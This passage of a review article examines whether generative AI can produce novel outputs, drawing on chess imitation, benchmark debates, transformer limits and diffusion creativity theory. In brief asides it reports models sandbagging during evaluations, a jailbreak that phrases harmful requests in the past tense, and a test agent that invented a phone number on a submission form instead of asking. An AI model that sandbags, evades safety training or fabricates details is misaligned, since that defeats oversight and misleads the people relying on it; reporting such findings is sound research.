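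One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, as in "8633, 89, 97". Its author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the second number from the first has to factorise, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for large enough primes. A model that predicts the results section of a scientific paper has to foresee what the scientists only had to observe and report. Predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing that person well, even though the person makes it without trying.

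Finzi and colleagues produced a small version of this effect. They generated sequences of 512 symbols from a random table giving the probability that each symbol follows another, then showed a model the table with some columns missing. The program that generated the data only looked up entries in the full table, but to predict well, the model had to estimate the missing entries from the sequence so far, and it learned to do so.

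Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a reply to Yudkowsky that a text predictor could eventually become much smarter than a human. But he objected that we can infer little about a system from the difficulty of a task it does badly. He gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the time isn't difficult. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, made the same point about people who try to predict winning lottery numbers, whose cleverness can't be judged by the difficulty of the task.

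This reply succeeds against Yudkowsky's larger claim that GPTs are training on a task "harder than being an actual human", because an objective that rewards more skill doesn't ensure that training produces it. It leaves standing the narrower claim, which Kulveit accepts, that predicting human text keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. In a later review posted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the reviewer makes a similar distinction and adds that the question was already losing practical importance by 2024, because developers also used synthetic data and other kinds of training.

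Christiano also asked where a model's useful ability comes from. A model might forecast a news event directly, or it might predict how a person would reason about the event step by step and use the conclusion. If the second method works better, part of the model's skill comes from copying human reasoning. The training objective is the same in both cases, so we can measure how large that part is only by experiment.

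### A chess model that outplayed its sources

In the same discussion, a commenter called titotal suggested a model trained only on human chess games as a test case. Titotal expected it to learn to play human chess and to lose badly to a chess engine. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, later ran a similar experiment with much weaker players. They trained small language models of 50 million parameters on text records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. The researchers then measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three strengths.

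The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage would normally score about 95% of the points, so the model with a cap of 1000 exceeded its cap by a large margin. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

These ratings depended on temperature, a setting in the sampling rule. Temperature 1 samples moves according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely moves. The models did best at 0.001, which is nearly the same as greedy decoding.

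Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator cannot beat its best source at temperature 1. Its choices are an average of the players' choices, so its expected result is an average of theirs, and an average can't exceed the best. A low temperature turns the average into a vote. Suppose there are three types of position, and each of three players knows one type perfectly but moves at random in the other two. Suppose also that every position has 30 legal moves and one best move. The player who knows the position always finds the best move, and each of the others finds it one time in 30, so the model gives it a probability of

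(1 + 1/30 + 1/30) / 3 ≈ 36%

Every other move gets a probability of (0 + 1/30 + 1/30) / 3, or about 2%. At temperature 1, the model finds the best move only 36% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it finds the best move almost every time in all three types of position, which none of the players could do.

The measurements fit this explanation. For the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average but much more in a few positions, as we would expect if the model was mainly avoiding individual players' blunders at critical moments.

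The mechanism fails when the players share their errors. If most of them fall for the same trap, the most common move is the wrong one, and a low temperature makes the model play it more consistently. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model stalled for a related reason. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Moves were less varied in the games capped at 1500 than in the weaker collections, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this. But they did not change the variety of the games while keeping the players' skill the same, so the model might have stalled because a small model that plays without seeing the board cannot get much beyond 1500.

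The experiment refutes the claim that a model trained purely by imitation can never outperform the people it imitates, but it is much weaker evidence about novelty. A low temperature favours the moves that players already choose most often, and Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise. In Sutton's terms, agreement among the players replaces the missing evaluation step. This removes blunders well, but it would also remove a brilliant move that only one player had found.

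### Concepts built into a scientific model

Scientists who build a model decide what it should predict, how to label its training examples and often what kind of solution it should prefer. They make these choices using existing concepts, and some philosophers think this limits how much the model can change science. Ratti argues that machine learning cannot change the basic concepts of molecular biology, because biologists need those concepts to label the data or interpret the results. Boge accepts that deep learning could prompt a radical change of concepts, but thinks this is unlikely unless people with the right unusual ideas happen to be there to interpret the results.

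In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion calls the general form of their reasoning the Concept-free Design Argument. She rejects both its premises, which are that strong novelty means a change in how we conceptualise phenomena, and that a model whose design relies on existing concepts will not bring about much change of this kind.

Champion disputes the premise about design, arguing that a label can identify something without explaining it. Her example is a neural network that predicts where aftershocks will follow a large earthquake. Its designers labeled locations using the existing concept of an aftershock, but this left open what determines where aftershocks occur. The network scored 0.849 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.583 for existing theoretical models. This gave researchers good reason to think they could improve the theory. They used the network's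 predictions to identify three physical quantities that explain nearly all the variation in those predictions.

Champion objects to the other premise because a result can greatly affect science without changing any basic concept. It might overturn a confident expectation or raise a question nobody had thought to ask. Ludwig and Mullainathan, for instance, trained a model on arrest records and photographs of defendants to predict whether judges would detain them before trial. They then generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the model's predicted chance of detention, and asked non-experts to describe the difference. They said the faces with the lower predicted chance were better groomed and "heavy-faced", two features that previous research had not identified. The model's predictions kept most of their power after the researchers controlled for already known visual traits.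 So the researchers used a model that had learned only to predict a conventional label, detained or released, to find a hypothesis they had not put into it.

Champion accepts that researchers limit what they can learn from a model if they refuse to revise the existing theory that defines or explains what they are studying. Her examples also concern discoveries that depend on both people and models. In the study of judges, the model detected the pattern, but people had to put it into words. She finds it plausible that deep networks form their own categories, but she is less sure that these categories make a stronger contribution to science, because people still have to work out what the categories mean.

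## Opposing views on whether benchmarks can measure systems that produce novel outputs

If running a model is often the only way to find out what it will do, testers who write their tasks beforehand may miss what matters most. This worry, in its present form, goes back to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which described large models as predictable on average but unpredictable in their particular abilities and outputs.

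### Predictable averages, unpredictable abilities

The loss, which is the quantity that pretraining minimises, falls predictably when developers increase model size, data and computing power together. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the measurements lie almost on a straight line, so developers can estimate a large model's loss before they train it. Ganguli and colleagues add that a lower loss tends to go with better results across many tasks.

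Performance on a single task can jump as models grow, even when average performance improves smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. Researchers dispute how far such jumps depend on the scoring method, and whether earlier scores could have predicted them. The average can stay smooth because one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. If three-digit addition were one of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, the rise from 8% to 80% would add 0.07 percentage points to the overall score. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

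Some abilities also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for them. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues gave models short descriptions of defendants from a Florida county and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm designed to assess that risk. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The researchers think nobody should use language models for this purpose, so a developer would be unlikely to put the task on a list of useful abilities. But once the researchers had thought of it, an ordinary percentage score was enough to measure it.

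### The case for aggregate scores

Defenders of benchmarks accept that a model may surprise its testers on one task, but they argue that the surprises largely average out over hundreds of tasks. On a test with 500 tasks, one unexpected success raises the score by only 0.2 percentage points. They also argue that if two laboratories run the same tasks in the same way, they can attribute a difference in scores to their systems. And a shared target prevents researchers from picking a flattering test after seeing their results. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) is critical of benchmarks but still cites the statistician David Donoho, who called shared targets the "secret sauce" behind decades of progress in machine learning.

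Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a more modest version of this view, in which a benchmark is an engineering tool, before arguing against it. Developers need a number they can compute quickly and explain easily. They can tolerate some doubt about what it measures, as long as it correlates with their own experience or with how well the model works in use. That correlation can hold even if nobody foresees the individual outputs.

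### The case against a fixed list

The opposing view is that no list of tasks written in advance can cover a system that people can ask to do almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. According to the report, such tests often make models look more useful than they are.

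Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot reveal every future failure, and that benchmarks miss risks from new domains and novel tasks. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models further to make them sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, researchers got around a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

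These studies show gaps in particular tests. Testers can add conspiracy theories and past-tense requests once they know about the problem, and a defender of benchmarks would say that this is how testing improves. The claim that gaps will always remain depends on the enormous range of possible uses, which two examples can only illustrate. But repairs are slow. Kapoor and colleagues point out that updating a benchmark can take months, and that some flaws become apparent only when a more capable model finds a shortcut the benchmark's designers had missed. Testers then have to rerun older models on the new version, which undermines the comparison over time that made the benchmark attractive.

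Sampling is also a problem. A small sample of tasks can represent a much larger set if people can say what the set contains. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a few hundred random pairs are enough to estimate how well a model adds all of them. Nobody can draw a random sample from "scientific research" because there is no complete list of what it contains, and a list could not include methods or concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

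### What an average assumes

Jo and Wilson want testers to state what connects their tasks to the ability they claim to measure, which the paper calls a theory of capability. Averaging already assumes one, which comes from the testing of people:

observed score = true score + random error

The errors must average zero and be unrelated to ability. Jo and Wilson consider this somewhat reasonable for people but not for language models, whose results shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the earlier conversation. They therefore add terms for these effects:

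observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the random error in the average score, but it doesn't remove an error that all the questions share. Suppose a benchmark's prompt format lowers a model's chance of success by five percentage points on every question. The model's average score will be five points too low whether the benchmark has 100 questions or 10,000. Wording causes a similar problem, because the same team usually writes all the questions and includes only one version of each.

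To see how much the theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source models on eight tasks with reworded questions and analysed the results in four ways. One was the plain average. Another was item response theory, a method from standardised testing, which in its simplest form estimates the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(a × ability − b)

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. The two methods generally ranked the models in the same order, but one model with the same accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions.

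The other two methods estimated separate skills. Their results mostly agreed, except that one method scored the models markedly higher on social reasoning. That method allowed for the possibility that the models had missed some questions because they lacked world knowledge.

The stable rankings support the practical defence of benchmarks, at least for simple tasks such as deciding which of two words comes first alphabetically. The disagreement about social reasoning is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to name a model's abilities. Jo and Wilson accept quick engineering benchmarks as legitimate, but want testers to publish their assumptions on an "Evaluation Card" and check whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories.

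### Why success is better evidence than failure

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability under the conditions of the test, but to show that it lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget they did not try. A failure may come from a real inability, weak elicitation, too little time or money, or a broken test environment. Bengio and colleagues say that because performance depends on prompts and examples, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. Experiments have also found models performing worse during evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging.

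Successes need checking too, because the model may have seen the answer during training or exploited a flaw in the scoring, or a person may have done the hardest part. An agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) may also succeed once without being reliable.

How much this asymmetry matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A company deciding whether to rely on an agent cares about its typical performance, so a failure caused by an awkward website still counts. A government looking for early warning of a dangerous ability cares about the best performance anyone could get from the agent. If the agent scores 40%, the government can't tell whether it is unable to do the other 60% of the tasks or can do all of them but often gets stuck for unrelated reasons.

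### Testing an agent in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. They can overstate it because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and developers increasingly use tasks that resemble benchmarks in reinforcement learning. Test questions also leak into training data, and sealed test environments leave out many of the complications of real work.

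Benchmarks understate ability when an agent fails because it meets a CAPTCHA or reaches a request limit. A person could clear such an obstacle in one run but not in hundreds. Benchmarks also understate ability when they leave out tasks that are too expensive to run. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, and nobody can put hundreds of tasks at that price into a benchmark.

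Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which testers give an agent a long, realistic task and closely study what it does. They distinguish these evaluations from ordinary benchmarks along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | Sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
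| Number of tasks | Many | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also to clear incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single dimension is decisive. The compiler experiment counts as an open-world evaluation even though the agents worked in a sealed environment.

In their own first experiment, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent combined the model Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, software that let it operate a virtual Mac. They were less interested in its programming than in whether it could handle security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review process. They told the agent about the test, reasoning that a success would demonstrate the ability with or without that information.

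The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, but the researchers attributed four interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure, such as a crash in OpenClaw. The one avoidable intervention came when the agent could not find login details it already had. After the team prompted it, the agent found a stored access key and continued.

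The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and switched to shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay version of the paper by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, counts this as a second error. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown the invented number or the cost saving. It also would not have shown that a sound switch in the finished app did nothing, because Apple approved the app anyway.

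The experiment provides only modest evidence about novel outputs, because a breathing-exercise app is not a new idea and the researchers chose the task and their main criterion of success, publication, before the run. They let the agent choose how to do the task, and its choices included the behaviour that a simple score would have missed. Testers can get some of the same benefit from an ordinary benchmark by reading its logs, as some already do.

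Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses tiny samples, that other researchers may be unable to reproduce a run, and that similar evaluations by different groups may not be comparable. The method is also poor at ranking agents. If one agent succeeds in 60% of attempts and another in 40%, and each gets one attempt, the better agent comes out ahead only 36% of the time. The worse one comes out ahead 16% of the time, and otherwise they tie.

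Judging the results requires experts and a lot of time. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may overlook something important. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent accomplished alone. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. An agent that attempts the same task a year later may find information online that was not available before.

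Open-world evaluations also need a theory of capability. The C compiler could compile the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a standard set of tests, but it was less efficient than GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work compressed into days, while critics saw a program well below professional standards. Both descriptions were fair, because it was unclear whether the experiment was meant to test sustained work on a long task or the quality of the finished software.

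### Where the two views part

Kapoor and colleagues present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, so evaluators can use both. The factual disagreement is mainly about whether scores on a benchmark's tasks predict performance on tasks outside it, and whether they still do once developers train on similar tasks. If they do, an incomplete list of tasks may be good enough. It also matters whether new abilities can be predicted from the scores of earlier models, which can be checked against the record of capability trends and forecasts.

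Another open question is how much failure rates fall when testers put more effort into elicitation. If all models improve by about the same amount, the original scores were too low but the rankings were right. If some improve much more than others, the rankings were wrong too.

For novel answers, the two sides need to know how often a scoring rule rejects a correct answer that its author did not foresee. Occasional random rejections only make a score less precise, but if they fall mostly on the strongest models, the benchmark understates the progress it was meant to measure.

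The views also differ on how rare the important outputs are. An average describes common behaviour well, but one dangerous output in a million may matter more than all the others. The number of samples limits what any test can establish about events that rare.

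## What a model's architecture and training objective rule out

Mathematics can show which outputs a given architecture excludes, and what a model would produce if it met its training objective perfectly.

### Every text is possible, but few are likely

The last layer of a language model computes a score z for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

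p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

The softmax gives every token a positive probability because the exponential of any number is positive, so plain random sampling can produce any text up to the length limit, including any proof, correct or incorrect.

Top-k sampling rules out many of these texts, but it restricts wording more than ideas, because another wording of the same idea may use only tokens that are among the k most likely at each step.

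Without a probability cut-off, a text can be in a model's support even if the model would almost never produce it. If a model gives each token of a particular 300-token text a probability of 0.99, it produces that exact text about 5% of the time. At 0.5 per token, the probability of the whole text is about 5 × 10^-91. No other token is more likely at any step, though, so the text may not look unusual at any point.

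The probabilities of all texts must add up to 1, which sets a tighter limit. For a given prompt, at most a trillion texts can each have a probability of one in a trillion or more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,410 texts of 300 tokens. For nearly all of these texts, the chance of sampling any particular one is therefore negligible, whatever the model. A model's practical limits depend on which texts training makes likely enough to appear, and a different prompt can change which ones those are.

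### Tokens that can never come first

The architecture also restricts how a model can divide probability among tokens. Before the softmax step, the network condenses the text so far into a list h of d numbers. Each token has its own list w of d numbers, and its score is

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Vocabularies usually contain far more tokens than the model's hidden vector h has numbers, so the model cannot set all the token scores independently. Yang, Dai and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2018.

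The effect is easiest to see with d = 1. Suppose three tokens have w = 1, 2 and 3, so that their scores are h, 2h and 3h. The third token scores highest when h is positive, and the first does when h is negative. The middle token can at best tie with the others, at h = 0, where its probability peaks at one third. Greedy decoding would practically never choose it, whatever the prompt, but random sampling still could.

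The same thing happens in higher dimensions when a token's w lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' lists. Its score is then a weighted average of theirs, so it can't exceed the largest of them. But points rarely fall inside such a hull in high dimensions, as Balestriero and colleagues argued about images. When Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez checked 150 public models in 2022, they found tokens of this kind in only 13. Those tokens were very infrequent and unlikely to affect output quality.

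### What a single pass cannot compute

A model can output a correct answer even if it has no way to work it out. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. A longer problem therefore gets more parallel computation but no more consecutive steps.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0 in a single pass, assuming the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length, and gates that can output the majority value of their inputs. Most complexity theorists think TC0 excludes some quite simple problems,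 though nobody has proved it. One example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. If they are right, no such transformer can give the ball's final position in a single pass for lists of every length.

Step-by-step reasoning lifts this limit. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap. Each written token also goes back through all the layers, so the model can perform more consecutive steps the more it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers allowed a polynomial number of such steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Allowing only a logarithmic number of steps adds little.

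A transformer's architecture places almost no limit on what it can compute if it can write out any number of intermediate steps. Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function given a suitable prompt. The prompt encodes a program, which the transformer carries out step by step, much as one computer can run any software.

The theorem refutes the claim that transformers as such cannot perform certain computations, but it doesn't show that training produces these abilities or that a particular trained model has them. The researchers constructed the parameters so that the transformer would interpret encoded programs. Training chooses parameters that predict text well, and the proof gives no reason to expect those parameters to implement an interpreter. The prompt also has to contain the method, so people must still know how to order the machine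 to perform the task, as Lovelace's condition requires.

### Why a perfect fit would only copy

Taken literally, the training objective rules out more than the architecture does. A language model minimises its average −log p on a fixed collection of text by giving each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in that collection. After an opening that occurs in only one document, only one continuation has a frequency above zero. If the context window covered whole documents, a model that fitted the collection perfectly would therefore generate only documents from that collection. A model with a softmax output can approach this result but not reach it, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

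Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain the same puzzle for image generators and work out what happens when the fit is imperfect. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. During training, the noisy version of an image y is

x = a·y + b·(random noise), with a² + b² = 1

where b rises from 0 to 1 as the image dissolves. The network learns to estimate the noise in x, and the objective penalises the squared error.

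The estimate with the lowest squared error is an average over everything that could have produced x, weighted by probability. With a finite training set, the only candidates are the training images. The probability that x came from image y is

W(y | x) = exp(−‖x − a·y‖² / 2b²) / Σ exp(−‖x − a·y′‖² / 2b²)

where ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences between pixels and Σ runs over all training images y′. The score, here a technical term, is the direction in which x should move to become more probable. For one training image, the noisy versions form a bell curve around a·y, and the slope of its logarithm is (a·y − x)/b². For the whole training set, the score is the weighted average of these slopes:

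s(x) = (1/b²) × Σ W(y | x) × (a·y − x)

Each training image thus pulls x towards itself, more strongly the more closely x already resembles it. Suppose the training set consists of two single-pixel images, black (−1) and white (+1), and x is 0.2. W for white is 59% when b is 0.8, and exceeds 99.9% when b has fallen to 0.2. As x moves towards an image, that image's weight rises and its pull strengthens, until x matches the image exactly.

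A diffusion model that met its objective perfectly would reproduce only training images. Kamb and Ganguli argue that any originality must therefore come from a failure to meet the objective, and they ask why this failure produces sensible new images instead of garbage.

### How locality and symmetry produce new images

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood (locality), and the same filters apply everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation symmetry). A network with these properties cannot compute the ideal score, because computing the weights W requires comparing whole images. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best approximation that each constraint allows.

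| Constraint | What the best-fitting model generates |
| --- | --- |
| None | Exact training images |
| Translation symmetry only | Training images shifted to other positions |
| Locality only | Mosaics of patches, each from the same position in some training image |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position in any training image |

With both constraints, the formula keeps its form, but W now compares the patch around one pixel with every training patch of the same size, so different regions can move towards different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the centre pixel of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

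Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A model that fits them perfectly can generate only those two. With 3 × 3 patches, an image is permitted if each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. Dividing an image 32 pixels wide into 16 two-pixel strips and colouring each one black or white already gives 2^16, or 65,536, permitted images.

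This is literally combinational creativity, since the patches are old and only their arrangement is new. It also explains a familiar defect in networks trained on pictures of clothing, which sometimes drew trousers with three legs. The theory predicts these too when given the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a neighbourhood less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a leg even though there are already two elsewhere.

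### How well the theory matches trained networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, and took the median over 100 images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and CelebA contains faces. ResNet and U-Net are network designs.

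| Trained network | r² of the patch theory | r² of the ideal score, which copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

These are close matches for the networks without attention, although the paper's main text gives 0.90 instead of 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The best patch size shrinks as the noise disappears. The researchers could not derive it, so they had to measure it on the trained networks that the theory is meant to predict.

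The theory matches a network's outputs less closely when the network uses attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. Such a network often seemed to turn the mosaic that the theory predicted into a coherent object. The U-Net trained on faces also broke translation symmetry, and the version of the theory that assumes only locality described it better, presumably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture.

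*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) reports a later comparison that is less favourable to the patch theory. The researchers reimplemented the theory and compared it with a stronger network trained on CIFAR-10, which gave an r² of 0.66. A Wiener filter, a classical linear method for removing noise, reached 0.72. A second trained network matched the first much more closely, at 0.93. A related formula reached 0.76 after the researchers adjusted it to match a trained network and added generated images to its source data, but this was still far below the second network's score.

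Niedoba and colleagues cite earlier findings that different diffusion models often turn the same noise into nearly identical images, even when trained on separate parts of a dataset. Two models with no training images in common cannot be building these images from the same pieces, so they must have learned something about the kind of data. This matters for the recombination view because it makes "mosaic" a less natural description of these models than of the small convolutional networks.

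Researchers also dispute whether the architecture causes locality. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, found similar locality in the best linear noise remover and traced it to correlations between pixels in the training images. On specialised datasets, the pattern of dependence looked drastically different. Both explanations may be partly right. The small ResNet's architecture imposes locality because the network cannot use anything outside a 17 × 17 window, but the statistics of the data seem to better explain locality in networks that can use the whole image.

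Limited training time also prevents a perfect fit. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on different numbers of small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters generated good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. At these rates, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before it learned to generate good images.

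Larger training sets delayed copying even when every step used the whole set, so that all the networks had processed each image equally often. Repetition therefore does not explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues think networks learn the smooth, general part of the score first and the irregular detail specific to their training images much later. Wider networks began to copy sooner. A network cannot represent the ideal score at all if the training set is large enough relative to the network's size. The novelty of a diffusion model's images thus depends on the training objective, the architecture, the amount of data and when training stops.

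### New and valid, but not everything valid

In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator can learn to produce new strings that obey an unknown rule, rather than whether it can fit examples perfectly. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) restates the problem as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates, which may be countably infinite. The adversary then reveals valid strings one at a time and eventually reveals all of them. After each one, the generator must output a valid string that it has not yet seen, and nobody tells it whether it was right.

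Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every such list, some generator produces only valid, new outputs after a finite number of rounds. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that identifying the hidden language under the same conditions is impossible even for some simple lists. A generator can therefore keep producing correct new examples without ever identifying the rule behind them.

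For example, suppose the hidden set is either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown lower limit upwards, where the limit is zero or negative. A generator will always be right if it outputs a positive integer larger than any in the examples so far. But it can't identify the set. If the lowest number so far is −7, the limit might be −7 or −700, or there might be no limit, because no finite number of examples can rule out a limit further down.

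In the same example, a generator that avoids any risk of invalid numbers can lose breadth. If the set has no lower limit, that generator never produces most of the negative numbers. A generator designed to cover all the integers produces invalid numbers whenever a limit exists. According to Li and colleagues, two other groups (Kalavasis and colleagues, and Charikar and Pabbaraju) have proved general trade-offs between producing only valid strings and covering all of them.

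Li and colleagues also show that for every countable list of languages, there is a generator for which the number of distinct examples needed depends only on the hidden language, not on their order. For some lists, including all finite ones, the same number works for every language on the list. After that many examples, the generator can treat its own outputs as further examples and continue without supervision.

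These theorems contradict the strongest reading of Sutton's joke, that what a generator produces without evaluation can be novel or good but never both. In the theorems, though, "good" means only valid, so a generator could meet the standard by counting upwards forever, without discovering anything. The theorems also allow the generator unlimited computing power, and they assume that the examples contain no errors and that the true language is on the list from the start. The results show that novelty and validity are compatible in principle, but leave open whether any real training method achieves both.

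### Next-token training on small open-ended tasks

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a real training method on tasks small enough to score exactly. They suspected that predicting one token at a time is a poor way to learn tasks that require planning, such as inventing the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer comes last, but the inventor has to think of it before choosing the spies and the shoes.

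In their simplest task, sibling discovery, a hidden network links parents to children, and the model has to write two children followed by the parent they share. Triangle discovery requires three points that are all linked to each other. In the other two tasks, the model writes a scrambled list of links that must join up into a single circle or a single line. Here only a new way of scrambling counts as original, so changing the names of the points is not enough. The score is

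creativity = (number of different outputs that are valid and absent from the training data) / (number of outputs)

If a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are copies, 10 are invalid and the remaining 30 include 10 repeats, it scores 0.2.

The proposed explanation for why next-token training does badly is that the model already has both children when it learns to predict the parent, so it only has to look up the parent they share. It then has little reason to learn to choose a parent first, and has to learn which second child can follow each first child. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The model can still learn the task, but it needs far more data.

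The experiments fit this account. Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with a method that makes the model predict all the tokens of an answer without seeing the earlier correct ones. The second method raised the creativity score of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on all four tasks, and by a factor of nearly five on the sibling and triangle tasks. The models trained on next tokens failed mostly by repeating training examples. A small text diffusion model also scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size. But small transformers gained little or nothing from predicting several tokens at once, which is a harder objective to train on.

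In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues changed the source of randomness by putting a meaningless random string before each training example and supplying new random strings at test time. The models then gave varied and original answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no chance. In several settings, they did better than models that relied on random sampling. This advantage partly reflected the sampling rule, because for the smaller transformer on the sibling and triangle tasks it appeared only when top-k sampling had excluded most of the alternatives. The researchers say they do not yet understand why arbitrary strings work so well.

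The result is evidence of inefficiency. The researchers say it does not prove impossibility, and they expect the gap to narrow as the training set grows. The tasks also test only a modest kind of novelty, since every new answer follows the same pattern as the training examples. In a first trial on summarising news articles, larger models trained to predict several tokens at once gave slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one dataset, but the gain was not always noticeable on another.

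Nagarajan and colleagues make no claim about how reinforcement learning or written-out reasoning would change these scores. They note that developers design those methods to improve single answers, whereas their own measure also rewards answers that differ from one another and from the training data. They also doubt that writing out candidate ideas one by one is an efficient way to find varied answers when there are very many possibilities.

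## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

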